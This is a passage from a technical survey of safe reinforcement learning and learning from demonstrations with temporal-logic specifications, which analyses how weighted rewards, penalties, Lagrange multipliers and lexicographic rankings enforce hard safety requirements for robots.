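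One option is to write down the rules that are already known and infer only the rest, as Watanabe and colleagues do. This protects the most important requirements from bad demonstrations, but it brings back the risk of writing them incorrectly. The written rules and the demonstrations can at least be checked against each other. If a demonstration violates a written rule, either the demonstrator or whoever wrote the rule has made a mistake, and someone can find out which before the robot starts learning.

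Another reply is that people can inspect an inferred formula more easily than a neural network. But someone who could not have written the formula may not notice that an "always" is missing. Questions about concrete runs are easier to answer, and the answers can reveal that a driver who never met a pedestrian during the demonstrations would still stop for one. Such questions are less useful for detecting a bad habit that demonstrators share, because a driver who sees nothing wrong with rolling through a stop sign will probably label that run acceptable too.

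## Whether a weighted reward can make a safety requirement hard

LfD-STL and AL-STL combine hard requirements and soft goals in one weighted sum, whereas constraint methods and shields keep them separate. Critics of weighting say that, whatever the weight, an agent will violate a hard requirement if it gains enough by doing so. The usual reply is to make the weight so large that the penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the weight must be and whether the published methods choose one that large.

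### How soft goals can outweigh a violation

Suppose the designer of a delivery robot uses LfD-STL with one hard requirement, never to hit anyone, and n soft goals, such as arriving, arriving soon and saving its battery. Each soft goal depends only on the hard requirement. With n + 1 specifications, the hard requirement has weight n + 1 and each soft goal has weight n. After the softmax, the hard requirement's weight is e (about 2.72) times that of each soft goal, however many soft goals there are.

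Now scale robustness to between −1 and 1, and take a demonstration that violates the hard requirement completely (−1) but meets every soft goal perfectly (1). Its score is

r = (n − e) / (n + e),

which is positive once n is 3 or more. The last column gives the score if the algorithm divides the weights by their sum instead of using the softmax.

| Soft goals | Share of hard requirement | Share of each soft goal | Score | Score with linear weights |
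|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −0.462 | −0.333 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.212 | −0.152 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.049 | 0.385 |
| 5 | 0.352 | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.573 | 0.802 |

This contradicts Puranic and colleagues' 2020 statement that bad demonstrations have negative rewards and always rank below good ones. The statement is true of the violated requirement's own robustness, but not of the weighted sum, which is the reward that violating states receive. With three soft goals, LfD-STL would therefore reward the robot for hitting someone.

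Ranking can make this worse. With five soft goals, a cautious run that scores 0.2 on every specification has a total of 0.2, while the run with the collision has a total of 0.296 and ranks higher. After the algorithm multiplies by rank, the collision state gets a reward of 0.59 and the goal state only 0.2.

The grid experiments by Puranic and colleagues could not have revealed the problem, because they arrange the soft goals in a chain, with speed ranked below reaching the goal. In a chain, the combined weight of the soft goals is never more than about 0.58 times that of the hard requirement, so a complete violation always gives a negative score. A shallow violation may still give a positive score if the soft goals are satisfied well enough. With the experiments' weights of 3, 2 and 1, perfect soft scores outweigh any violation whose scaled robustness is above about −0.5.

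Q-learning is changed in two ways, by adding the hard requirements' robustness to the reward and by ending the episode at a violation, but these are only partial safeguards. In the five-goal example, normalisation raises the collision state's reward to 1. If the robustness there is −1, the robot gets nothing for entering and loses any reward it could have got later, so it will probably stay away. But if the robustness is −0.2, the robot gets 0.8 for entering. Computing the penalty for a bad demonstration from the violated hard requirements alone would be more reliable, because the penalty would then always be negative.

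AL-STL has a similar problem, because its score (total robustness minus λ times the pairwise differences) treats all specifications alike. Suppose the first of three specifications is hard. A run with robustness values (−1, 3, 3) has a total of 5 and differences of 8, so it scores 5 − 8λ. A run with values (1, 1, 1) satisfies all three specifications and scores 3. The run that violates the hard specification scores higher whenever λ is below 0.25.

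Puranic and colleagues set λ to 0.9 for reaching a target and placing a cube, and to 0.3 for opening a door. Both settings rank these two runs correctly. But a shallower violation can still win:

| Run (hard, soft, soft) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3, 3) | 5 | 2.6 | −2.2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (−0.1, 3, 3) | 5.9 | 4.04 | 0.32 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

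Even at λ = 0.9, the run that slightly violates the hard requirement scores higher than the one that narrowly satisfies everything. Some pair of runs is misranked this way for every λ below 1, so tuning λ can't make the requirement hard.

AL-STL has no safeguard of its own against this, because it decides which runs to keep by comparing the same scores. In its FrozenLake tests, the learned weights for avoiding holes, reaching the goal and taking few steps all converged to one third. The agent still succeeded every time, but falling into a hole ends the game, so no run can go through a hole and then reach the goal. A robot that can knock someone over and carry on lacks that protection. Keeping only runs that satisfy every hard requirement would at least prevent the algorithm from learning its next reward from runs that violate one.

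### How large a penalty must be

These examples show only that particular weights are too small. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. No run can earn more than 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100, and a safe policy earns at least 0. If an action is certain to cause an immediate violation, a one-off penalty above 100 makes that action worse than following the safe policy, whatever the agent earns afterwards.

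If the action causes a violation only with probability p, the expected penalty is p times the penalty K. The condition becomes

K > 100 / p.

In the worst case, a 1% risk may therefore need a penalty of 10,000, and a 0.1% risk a penalty of 100,000. In general, the penalty must exceed the extra reward from the risky policy divided by the extra risk. For example, if a shortcut adds 2 to the reward and 1% to the risk, the penalty must be above 200.

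The method stops working when the robot can reduce its risk gradually, for instance by driving a little slower past a pedestrian. Each small increase in speed may then add very little risk. With a finite penalty, the best policy keeps speeding up until the next gain in reward no longer outweighs the expected penalty from the added risk, so the size of the penalty determines how much risk the policy accepts in return for reward.

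Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a similar bound for tasks without discounting in which a violation ends the run. Their penalty is

(R_max − R_min) × D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D is the longest expected time to finish under any policy that is sure to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and the factor 1/C plays the same role as 1/p. They prove that with any larger penalty, the best policy has the lowest possible chance of a violation. (Read literally, their definition makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so it presumably covers only policies that differ in safety.) They also claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. This can't be true in general, since a robot with a well-paid safe goal beside it needs no penalty at all.

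A delay between the mistake and the violation raises the required penalty too. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume deterministic motion and a violation at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable. From then on, the agent stays in the unsafe state and pays K at every step. They prove that the agent prefers safe actions if

K > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

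With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K must exceed about 0.11 per step for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and 151 for 500 steps. The first figure is small because a violation stops the agent from earning any more reward. Because the required K grows with the delay, Thomas and colleagues have the agent use a learned model to predict a short way ahead. On four simulated walking and running robots, their method earned competitive rewards with fewer violations than several model-free safety methods, though the predictions may have contributed as much as the penalty.

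Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give the most general defence of penalties. They prove that for deterministic systems, under mild conditions, some finite penalty always makes the best policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. That policy is also the best of all the safe policies, and a larger penalty doesn't change this. In theory, designers of such systems can therefore choose a very large penalty, but Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that this can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. With a penalty of 10,000, an error of one percentage point in the estimated risk changes an action's estimated value by 100, which is as much as the total reward available from the task.

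### When no fixed weight gives the right policy

Some requirements set a limit on risk above zero, as in the PCTL formulas that Zhou and Li used. A large enough penalty may then be too cautious, and a smaller one may skip past the policy the designer wants. Suppose the designer accepts at most a 5% chance of a violation and the robot has three policies:

| Policy | Chance of violation | Reward | Reward after penalty K |
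|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 5% | 11 | 11 − 0.05K |
| Fast | 20% | 20 | 20 − 0.2K |

The medium policy is the best one within the limit. It beats the slow policy only if the penalty K is below 20, and the fast policy only if K is above 60. No penalty meets both conditions, so the robot always chooses the slow or fast policy. If the limit were zero, the robot would correctly choose the slow policy with any penalty above 50.

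Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same point with the problem of minimising cos x, for x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°, but minimising the weighted sum cos x + c sin x gives 0° or 90° for every weight c. They argue that designers should start from the constraint whenever a requirement is non-negotiable.

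Critics of weighted rewards also object that weights make decisions about safety hard to see. Anyone can check and dispute a limit such as "at most 5%". A developer who lowers a penalty from 80 to 40 relaxes the safety requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

A constrained MDP keeps the two quantities separate. The agent maximises its expected reward J_R while keeping its expected cost J_C, for example the number of violations, at or below a limit d. The usual method combines them with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

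maximise J_R − λ (J_C − d),

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d)).

The algorithm alternates between these two steps. While the agent exceeds the limit, λ rises and violations are penalized more heavily. When the agent is within the limit, λ falls and the task reward has more relative weight. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size α is zero.

The designer still has to choose the step size α, but this is usually easier than choosing a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class, and tried the same 20 numbers as penalties and as step sizes. None of the penalties brought the average to within one percentage point of 70%, but 15 of the step sizes did. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier rose too slowly.

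In the three-policy example, λ would rise above 50 while the robot drives fast, then fall below 50 while it drives slowly. Over all of training, the robot would drive fast about a quarter of the time, for an average risk of 5%. But the policy the designer saves at the end might be the fast one, with a risk of 20%. Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the changes in λ when training oscillates. Even a correct solution may mix the two policies, because the limit applies to the average over runs. A constrained MDP is therefore not enough for a requirement that every run must satisfy, unless the limit is zero.

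*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to temporal logic. PPO-LTL is its version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It translates each LTL rule into an automaton that tracks the run and produces a cost when the agent breaks the rule. Multipliers then turn the costs into penalties. The table shows results from the CARLA driving simulator, with the spread over three training runs.

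| Method | Collision rate | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% |
| PPO with a multiplier but no LTL | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% |

The strict version's collision rate is 45% lower than PPO's, but the ranges overlap and no method drove a quarter of the route. When Zhang and colleagues removed the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, almost the same as with the rule. The strict version ended with an average cost of 0.25, far above its limit of 0.02, and a multiplier of only 0.03, which probably rose too slowly to enforce the limit. In a second environment, where a robot moves between coloured zones, PPO-LTL hit walls in 4.3% to 4.7% of cases, compared with 3.7% for plain PPO.

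Zhang and colleagues still weight the rules themselves, counting more serious violations more heavily, and their theoretical analysis sets a single limit on the weighted total. Under such a limit, the agent could make up for an extra collision by drifting out of its lane less often. Their description of the algorithm instead gives each rule its own limit and multiplier, which prevents this trade.

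### Separating imitation from safety corrections

In imitation learning, the quantity that competes with safety is closeness to the demonstrations. The obvious approach is to add a safety penalty to the imitation loss. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* shows why a common type of penalty always falls short. Suppose the demonstrator's action is 2 and the largest safe action is 1. If both the imitation error and the violation are squared, and the violation has weight λ, the best compromise is

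1 + 1 / (1 + λ).

The action is 1.09 with λ = 10 and 1.01 with λ = 100. It never reaches the safe range, because a squared penalty becomes flat as the violation approaches zero. A penalty proportional to the violation would avoid this problem in this example if its weight were large enough.

The paper's own method alternates between imitation and safety corrections. After each imitation step, the algorithm finds the safe action closest to the one the network proposes in each sampled state, then trains the network for several steps towards those safe actions. The trained network runs without a filter. In theory, if these corrections reliably move the network's actions towards the safe set, enough of them will make the policy safe on the training states.

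The main test was simulated car racing, where an episode counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned too far from the track's direction. The expert controller that provided the demonstrations violated these limits in 26% of episodes, and the policy trained by plain cloning did so in 15%. The table gives the share of violating episodes for the two safety methods at each weight.

| Safety weight | Penalty in the loss | Interleaved corrections |
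|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 20.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 18.9% | 1.7% |

With each method at its best weight, interleaving had about a sixth as many violations as the penalty, and its lap times matched those of plain cloning. Interleaving still has a weight, which sets the size of the correction steps, and at weights of 0.1 and 1 it did worse than the penalty. Its advantage is that the designer only needs to make the weight large enough, whereas raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and less safe.

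The two versions of a self-adjusting multiplier violated the limits in 13% and 16% of episodes, about as often as plain cloning. The theory doesn't explain interleaving's success, because only 6% to 7.5% of states needed a correction and the theorem's conditions failed. The corrections seem to have worked mainly by changing which states the car visited during data collection. Interleaving still violated the requirement in 1% of episodes, so it did not make the requirement hard. Filtering the expert's actions while it drove removed every violation and added 0.05 seconds per lap.

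### Ranking requirements instead of weighting them

A lexicographic objective compares policies on the most important requirement first and uses the next one only to break ties. For the demonstrations above, it would rank every run with a collision below every run without one, regardless of how many soft goals each run met.

The first comparison should record only violations, for example by using the smaller of the robustness and zero. If it used the full robustness, a policy with one more centimetre of clearance would always rank above one with less, even if only the second reached the destination. Similarly, if policies are compared by their probability of violation, one with a 0.100% risk would rank above one with a 0.101% risk even if the first never finished the task. Designers can count two policies as tied when they differ by less than a small tolerance, but they then have to choose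 its size.

If violations come in steps of at least δ and the soft goals can add at most B to the score, a weight greater than B / δ gives the same ranking as a lexicographic order. On a grid, δ might be one cell. With continuous distances, these steps can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight is enough. This is why shallow violations caused problems in both LfD-STL and AL-STL.

Rulebooks, a format for ranking the rules of self-driving cars, can leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Each rule measures how badly a run violates it. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. So a car may cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist if the cyclist's safety ranks higher. If one run is noisier and the other is jerkier, and the rules on noise and jerk are unranked relative to each other, the rulebook doesn't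 determine which run is better. The priority graph in LfD-STL contains the same information, but the method converts it into numbers and adds them up, which loses the strict priority.

*Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018) applies the separation to the automatic construction of controllers. The designer supplies a hard LTL formula and several soft safety formulas of the form "always ψ". The algorithm first determines whether any controller can satisfy the hard formula. If so, it looks for the controller that satisfies the hard formula and best satisfies the soft ones.

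*Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) extends this to arbitrary soft LTL formulas, each with a list of acceptable relaxations. For example, a designer might relax "always keep the corridor clear" to "keep it clear from some point on". For controllers up to a given size, the paper translates the problem into MaxSAT, in which a solver must satisfy every hard condition while maximizing the total weight of the soft conditions it satisfies. Weights still settle conflicts among the soft goals, but no combination of them can override a hard formula. If no controller can satisfy the hard formula, the method does not return one.

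### The case for weights

The practical argument for a weighted reward is that it works with almost any learning algorithm. The designer adds one number to the reward and needs no model of the environment, no solver and no second training loop. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weighted reward is often good enough, and that penalties suit preferences without a clear threshold. They also concede that a policy that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

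Weights can also outperform constraint methods in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had an agent estimate, without a model, its penalty from the highest and lowest values it had learned. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the run. The agent failed much less often than agents trained with two standard constraint methods, even with their cost limit set to zero. It earned less reward, partly because it took longer routes. When the researchers made a grid environment more random, the agent learned a larger penalty, as the 1/p rule predicts. The method covers only violations that end the run, and it treats them all equally seriously.

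The strongest argument for a weighted reward is that it always ranks the available actions, even when requirements conflict. Suppose a delivery robot must always stay on the pavement and always keep one metre away from pedestrians, and someone steps in front of it where the pavement is narrow. No action satisfies both requirements. Maximum realizability would have shown in advance that no controller exists, and a shield would have no action left to allow. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising during training, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful warning, but the robot still has to act. If the penalties in a weighted reward grow with the size of the violation, the reward favours small violations over large ones.

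A lexicographic order also resolves conflicts between requirements, but sometimes with a worse result than a weighted reward. If keeping one metre from pedestrians ranks first, the robot would drive into traffic to avoid passing someone at 99 centimetres. With sensible weights, it would pass at 99 centimetres. A designer who prefers that outcome doesn't regard the one-metre rule as hard, and could make a shorter distance the hard requirement and treat the rest of the metre as a soft goal.

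## What demonstrations add, including unsafe ones, once a specification is given

When a formula already names the goal and the obstacles, an algorithm can test any run against it. Supporters of demonstrations argue that recordings of people doing the task are still useful, because finding a good run is harder than recognising one and because people have preferences nobody has written down. Unsafe demonstrations are harder to defend. LfD-STL learns from them, but many imitation methods filter them out, and collecting them can hurt someone.

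### Comparison with a learner that had no formula

In 2020, Puranic and colleagues compared LfD-STL with maximum causal entropy IRL. On the 5 × 5 grid, the robot had to go from the bottom left corner to the top right. The true reward was 2 at the goal, 0 in two forbidden cells and 1 everywhere else. LfD-STL used its usual three specifications on the grid (avoid obstacles, reach the goal, arrive quickly) and similar ones for FrozenLake. For the mountain car, the only specification was to reach the flag eventually. IRL learned from optimal demonstrations, whereas the demonstrations for LfD-STL could include slow, incomplete or unsafe runs.

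| Task | IRL: demonstrations | IRL: seconds | LfD-STL: demonstrations | LfD-STL: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3.77 | 3 | 2.62 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 6.81 | 5 | 2.74 |
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 150 | 3.96 | 4 | 2.81 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 800 | 13.18 | 5 | 3.11 |
| Mountain car | 10–20 | over 60 | 2–3 | 2.95 |

The published demonstration counts are inconsistent. For IRL on the 5 × 5 grid, the paper's table gives 70, its main text "at least 60" and its appendix "over 40", while a caption in Puranic's dissertation gives 50. The count for LfD-STL varies between two and three. IRL therefore needed between 13 and 35 times as many demonstrations as LfD-STL, depending on which counts are used.

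Puranic and colleagues also judged LfD-STL's reward to be more accurate, apparently by comparing plots. Presumably the goal and the obstacles stood out more clearly in it. It can't have been closer to the true reward in every cell, because LfD-STL gives zero to any cell that no demonstrator entered, while the true reward of an ordinary cell was 1.

A larger problem is that only LfD-STL had the specification, which relies on a map of the obstacles. According to the dissertation, IRL learned a separate reward for each cell, so its demonstrations had to cover the whole grid. A fairer baseline would give IRL one feature for obstacles and another for the goal, so it would learn a few weights instead of 25. The gap between the two methods reflects both the value of grading the demonstrations and the value of knowing the map.

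The clearest example is the two-goal task, in which the robot had to visit both goals on a 7 × 7 grid. IRL failed even with 300 demonstrations. It learned no penalty for the obstacles and treated the goals as alternative endpoints, so some of its policies visited only one. LfD-STL found a safe and fast route through both. Like IRL's, its reward table can't record which goals the robot has visited, so its success depended on searching over the possible orders of visiting them. Both of its demonstrations were good, so its rule gave the obstacles a reward of zero. The robot must have avoided them because Q-learning checked the hard requirement during training. The result therefore supports using the formula during training, but it isn't evidence that grading the demonstrations helped.

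When 20% of moves went astray, IRL needed about 300 demonstrations on the 5 × 5 grid and over 1,000 on the larger FrozenLake map. LfD-STL used four on the 5 × 5 grid. Even with 300 demonstrations, both causal entropy IRL and the older maximum entropy version gave a positive reward to an obstacle in the top row, whereas LfD-STL gave it a negative one. Puranic compared the rewards, not the policies, so there is no IRL success rate to compare with the 81% achieved by LfD-STL's policy. In the continuous driving task, he varied the assumed noise tenfold and the number of samples around each state from 2 to 30, again examining only the inferred rewards. Eight drives produced a plausible reward map, but the experiment did not test whether a car trained on it would drive safely.

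Djeumou and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, giving the same learner the same demonstrations and features with and without a formula. In one test, an agent that could see only the walls beside it had to leave a small maze, and 10% of its moves slipped. One feature already marked the bad cells, and the formula added a requirement to avoid them with probability at least 0.9. When the expert could see the whole maze and the learner couldn't, policies without memory or a formula received 57% less reward than when both had the same limited view. With the formula, the expert's extra knowledge made almost no difference. Giving the policy memory but no formula reduced the loss to 18%.

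In a harder game, the agent had to reach an exit without two moving players detecting it. The learner failed without the formula and found an optimal policy with it. In a simulated village, ten demonstrations often crossed gravel, which the true reward penalised heavily. Only the learner with a formula reached its target without touching gravel.

These results show that a formula can add a great deal to demonstrations. Measuring what demonstrations add to a formula requires comparing a learner given both with one given only the formula.

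### Comparison with a hand-written reward

Puranic and colleagues came closer to this when they compared LfD-STL with ordinary Q-learning on hand-written rewards, counting the steps each agent spent exploring per training episode. On the larger FrozenLake map, LfD-STL explored less. In the mountain-car task, its step counts varied more, but its worst average was still better than Q-learning's best. LfD-STL's FrozenLake rewards also transferred to three new maps with the holes moved, where the agent learned to reach the goal.

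However, the demonstrations for these tasks came from Q-learning agents that had already solved them, so a full count would include the steps that trained those agents. The saving in steps still holds if a person can click a path across the grid in a few seconds, or if one set of demonstrations serves many maps. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because LfD-STL checked any hard requirements a task had during training and plain Q-learning did not.

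### Learning from the formula alone

The simplest way to learn without demonstrations is to let the agent try actions and reward each complete run with its robustness. The agent gets little guidance this way, because it receives one number after perhaps hundreds of actions. Recent methods use the structure of the formula to give feedback at every step.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) splits a formula into places to reach and conditions to maintain. If the robot must visit A and B within 160 steps, the algorithm picks a time for each, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B. It rewards the agent for approaching and reaching each place on time, and penalizes it for breaking a condition it must maintain. During training, the algorithm learns which combinations of times are promising.

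They tested ten formulas on each of five simulated systems. The average success rate was 87.5% for a simple moving point, 86.5% for a quadrotor and 61.6% for a four-legged robot. Most of the alternatives, which also learned without demonstrations, stayed below 10% on the last two. On the moving point, Meng and colleagues also tested parts of the reward separately:

| Reward during training | Success rate |
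|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and a penalty for broken "always" conditions | 46.9% |
| The same, plus closeness to the next subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

Closeness to the next subgoal made the largest difference. Like the reward that rises along a demonstrated path in LfD-STL, it shows the agent which way is forward. In open space, a designer can derive this signal from the formula without demonstrations. In a building with dead ends, however, the straight-line distance may lead the robot into a corner that a demonstrated path avoids. Demonstrations should therefore help most where the route is hard to find.

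Demonstrations also reduce the amount of practice an agent needs. For the quadrotor, Meng and colleagues used 512 parallel simulations and 4,000 rounds of training, with runs of 100 steps of 0.1 seconds each. If every simulation completed one run per round, training took about 205 million steps, or 237 days of flying. The agent also learns about forbidden regions by entering them and being penalized. That much flying and those violations are acceptable in a simulator but not on a real aircraft.

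Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first compute a "tube" from the formula, a region that moves over time and is built so that any run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The agent's reward is its distance from the tube's edge, counted as positive inside and negative outside. The tube is in effect a computed demonstration with a safety margin around it. Computing the tube took about a minute for a wheeled robot, 25 seconds for a cart-pole and less than a second for a spacecraft. Training then took about an hour for the wheeled robot and 15 minutes for each of the others.

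The researchers show example runs but give no success rates. In the cart-pole run, the cart briefly left its tube, and they acknowledge that this could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting. The reward may have contributed, because it adds together the margins for the cart's position and the pole's angle, so a well-balanced pole can make up for a misplaced cart.

Another approach uses a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives a reward at each stage. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) constructs one automatically, with clocks to track deadlines. On five simulated systems, the agent had to move to one side, then to the other, without going too far. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. After 400,000 training steps, agents with the reward machine satisfied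 the easier version in every evaluation run and the harder one in nearly every run. Agents that learned from robustness and a record of past observations did much worse on the harder version.

The definition of the centre printed in that paper requires x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −2, which no position satisfies. This is presumably a misprint, since the agents succeeded. Demonstrations can expose such mistakes before training, whatever the learning method, because a designer who checked one correct run against the printed formula would see it fail.

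*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to trigger transitions in hand-written reward machines. The agent had to pick up a key and then open a door. On a 7 × 7 grid, it did no better than an agent with an ordinary reward. On a 12 × 12 grid, it averaged a reward of 0.979, while the agent with the ordinary reward averaged 0.197, which is what it would average if one of its five training runs succeeded.

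In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' second task, a cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B while balancing a pole. Some agents stayed in A, where they earned a small reward at every step. The researchers wrote a formula that described being stuck there and ended the episode whenever it held. All ten training runs then reached B. Someone first had to notice the problem and describe it, but a recording of a person moving the cart from A to B might have solved it without that work.

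Formula-only methods also depend on someone listing the hazards. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) considers robots that work beside people, where nobody can rigidly define or simulate every catastrophe, and suggests that some form of imitation may be the only workable approach. LfD-STL has part of the advantage of imitation, because the demonstrations give the agent reward only along the recorded paths, so it has some reason to stay near them. An agent that learns from the formula alone may take any route the formula permits, including one past a hazard nobody listed.

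### Whether unsafe runs are worth having

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* that failed runs are often already available, because people learn tasks such as driving by trial and error. Labelling a run as a failure is easy even when writing a reward function is hard. When expert successes are scarce, a non-expert with a safe simulator can also demonstrate many ways to fail.

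Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL. The policy still matches the feature totals of the successful runs, but the reward gets a second set of weights that pushes it away from the failures:

w_F = (μ_π − μ_F) / λ.

Here μ_π is the current policy's expected feature totals, μ_F is the average totals in the failed runs, and λ controls how much the failures count. Suppose the failed runs enter a hazard once on average, the current policy enters it 0.2 times, and λ is 0.5. The hazard's extra weight is (0.2 − 1) / 0.5 = −1.6, which penalizes entering it. If the policy and the failed runs both reach the goal 90% of the time, the goal's extra weight is zero, so a crash on the way to the goal doesn't teach the robot to avoid the goal. The algorithm starts with a large λ, so it ignores the failures at first, and then gradually reduces λ.

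Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a planning benchmark and on a robot that had to reach a target without getting in the way of a moving obstacle, using both simulated and real data. The method learned faster and generalised better than the same kind of IRL trained without failed demonstrations, especially when there were few successful ones. This is fairly direct evidence that failed runs carry useful information, but neither learner was given a formula.

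A label for the whole run also does not show what went wrong. If the drivers who crashed also tended to keep left, the method may penalise keeping left. A formula can identify the moment of the crash. It can also replace the hand labelling that some earlier methods required. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes one that needed someone to label the failures and sort them into runs that overshot the goal and runs that fell short. With a formula for each kind of error, a computer could sort thousands of logged runs.

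Other researchers have also used failures. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include failed grasps that earlier methods often filtered out. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from past failures, and reward the difference. Their method performs competitively with existing ones. However, behaviour that differs from past failures doesn't necessarily succeed, as when a robot avoids crashing by standing still.

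The first argument against unsafe demonstrations is that they can be dangerous to collect. Clicking on an obstacle in a grid, as in Puranic's experiments, harms no one, but it would be wrong to drive a real car into a pedestrian to record a demonstration. Logs of past accidents avoid this problem, but they leave out accidents that could happen and haven't yet.

A monitor may also make the bad runs redundant. With a map of the grid, a designer can apply "d ≥ 1" to every cell and penalise all the obstacles before training starts. The bad run on the 5 × 5 grid marked only the obstacle it entered, which was one of two forbidden cells. Recorded violations can also go out of date. If a hole moves after a demonstrator falls into it, as in the FrozenLake tests, the old penalty applies to safe ice, whereas a monitor uses the new map.

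The 2020 experiments do not include retraining without the bad runs. But LfD-STL succeeded without any such runs on the two-goal 7 × 7 grid, the larger FrozenLake map and the mountain car, so it doesn't always need them.

Unsafe runs should be more valuable when a monitor can recognise a violation only as it happens. For example, a recording of a skid shows how fast a car can take an icy bend, which the rule "stay on the road" does not specify. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots did badly without their safety filter partly because their data contained so few near-collisions. However, LfD-STL would make poor use of the skid recording, because it penalises the states off the road and gives zero to the excessive speed that came before them. The agent would have to learn the connection between speed and leaving the road through its own training.

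### An experiment that would separate the effects

A controlled test would keep the task, the learning algorithm and the amount of training fixed, and change only the information available to the learner. For example:

| Version | Good runs | Bad runs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | 4 | 0 | yes |
| C | 4 | 2 | yes |
| D | 6 | 0 | yes |
| E | 4 | 0 | yes, and it marks every known forbidden state before training |
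| F | 4 | 2 | no, only the labels "good" and "bad" |

Comparing B with A would measure what good demonstrations add to a formula. Comparing C with D would show whether a bad run helps more than another good one, and comparing C with E would show whether the bad run contains anything a monitor could not have flagged. Comparing C with F would measure what the formula adds beyond its labels. Versions A to E would all need the same formula-based reward, such as closeness to the next subgoal, so that only their demonstrations and marked states differed.

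The researchers should run A to E both with and without checks on the hard requirements during training, since those checks could hide the effect of the bad runs. They should also count collisions separately from late arrivals and include the cost of producing the demonstrations. A hundred trials per version would be too few, since reliably distinguishing an 81% success rate from 85% takes about 1,400 per version. Each version also needs several training runs, because results can vary by chance from one run to the next.

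The answer probably depends on the hazards, so the test needs at least two tasks. E should do about as well as C on a grid with a complete map, but C could do better on an icy road where nobody knows the safe speed in advance, if the algorithm learns from both the skid and the seconds before it.

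## What safety guarantee remains under chance and unknown dynamics

A controlled comparison of demonstrations would measure how often each policy fails over a finite number of runs. A low failure rate in such a test is not enough to meet a hard requirement of the form "always ψ". How much more is needed depends on what "always" means when moves can go wrong by chance, and on what the designer knows about the robot's environment.

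### What a safe recording establishes

One recorded violation refutes "always ψ", but a recording without a violation shows only that ψ held while it lasted. In the grid experiments of Puranic and colleagues, "always" runs from the first step to the end of the demonstration, so a recording that stops one step before a collision breaks no hard requirement. The one exception is a violation-free run that returns to a state it has already visited, when the world is deterministic and the demonstrator's action depends only on the state. The same loop then repeats forever, so the recording shows that ψ always holds.

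The label "good" also describes a single run, not the policy behind it. A demonstrator who hits an obstacle in one run out of ten will still produce two good runs in a row 81% of the time, and five in a row 59% of the time. LfD-STL typically uses two to five demonstrations, so a set of only good runs is weak evidence that the demonstrator is safe, and even weaker evidence that a robot trained on those runs is safe. If a requirement tolerates some risk, one bad run does not show that the policy violates it.

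### Three meanings of "always" under chance

In a random world, a designer who requires ψ to hold always could mean three different things:

- Zero risk: no possible run ever violates ψ.
- A per-run limit: the chance that a run violates ψ at any point is at most ε.
- A per-step limit: at each step, the chance that ψ fails at that step is at most ε.

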